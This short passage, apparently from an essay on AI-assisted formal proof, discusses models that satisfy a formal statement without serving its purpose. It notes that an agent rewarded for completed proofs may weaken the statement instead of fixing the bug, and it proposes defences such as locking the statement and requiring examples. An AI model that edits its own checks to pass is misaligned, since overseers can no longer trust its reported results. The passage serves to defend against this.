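But a model that tries more ideas is also more likely to find one that satisfies the statement without serving its purpose, whether or not it intends to. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A developer can prevent that by keeping the statement where the agent can't edit it. Requiring an example that meets the statement's conditions would also have exposed the mistake with 3^x = 5.

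After upgrading the model, a developer who uses a sound checker doesn't have to remeasure how often the checker accepts invalid proofs. The specification still needs another review, because the old model may have been too weak to find its gaps.
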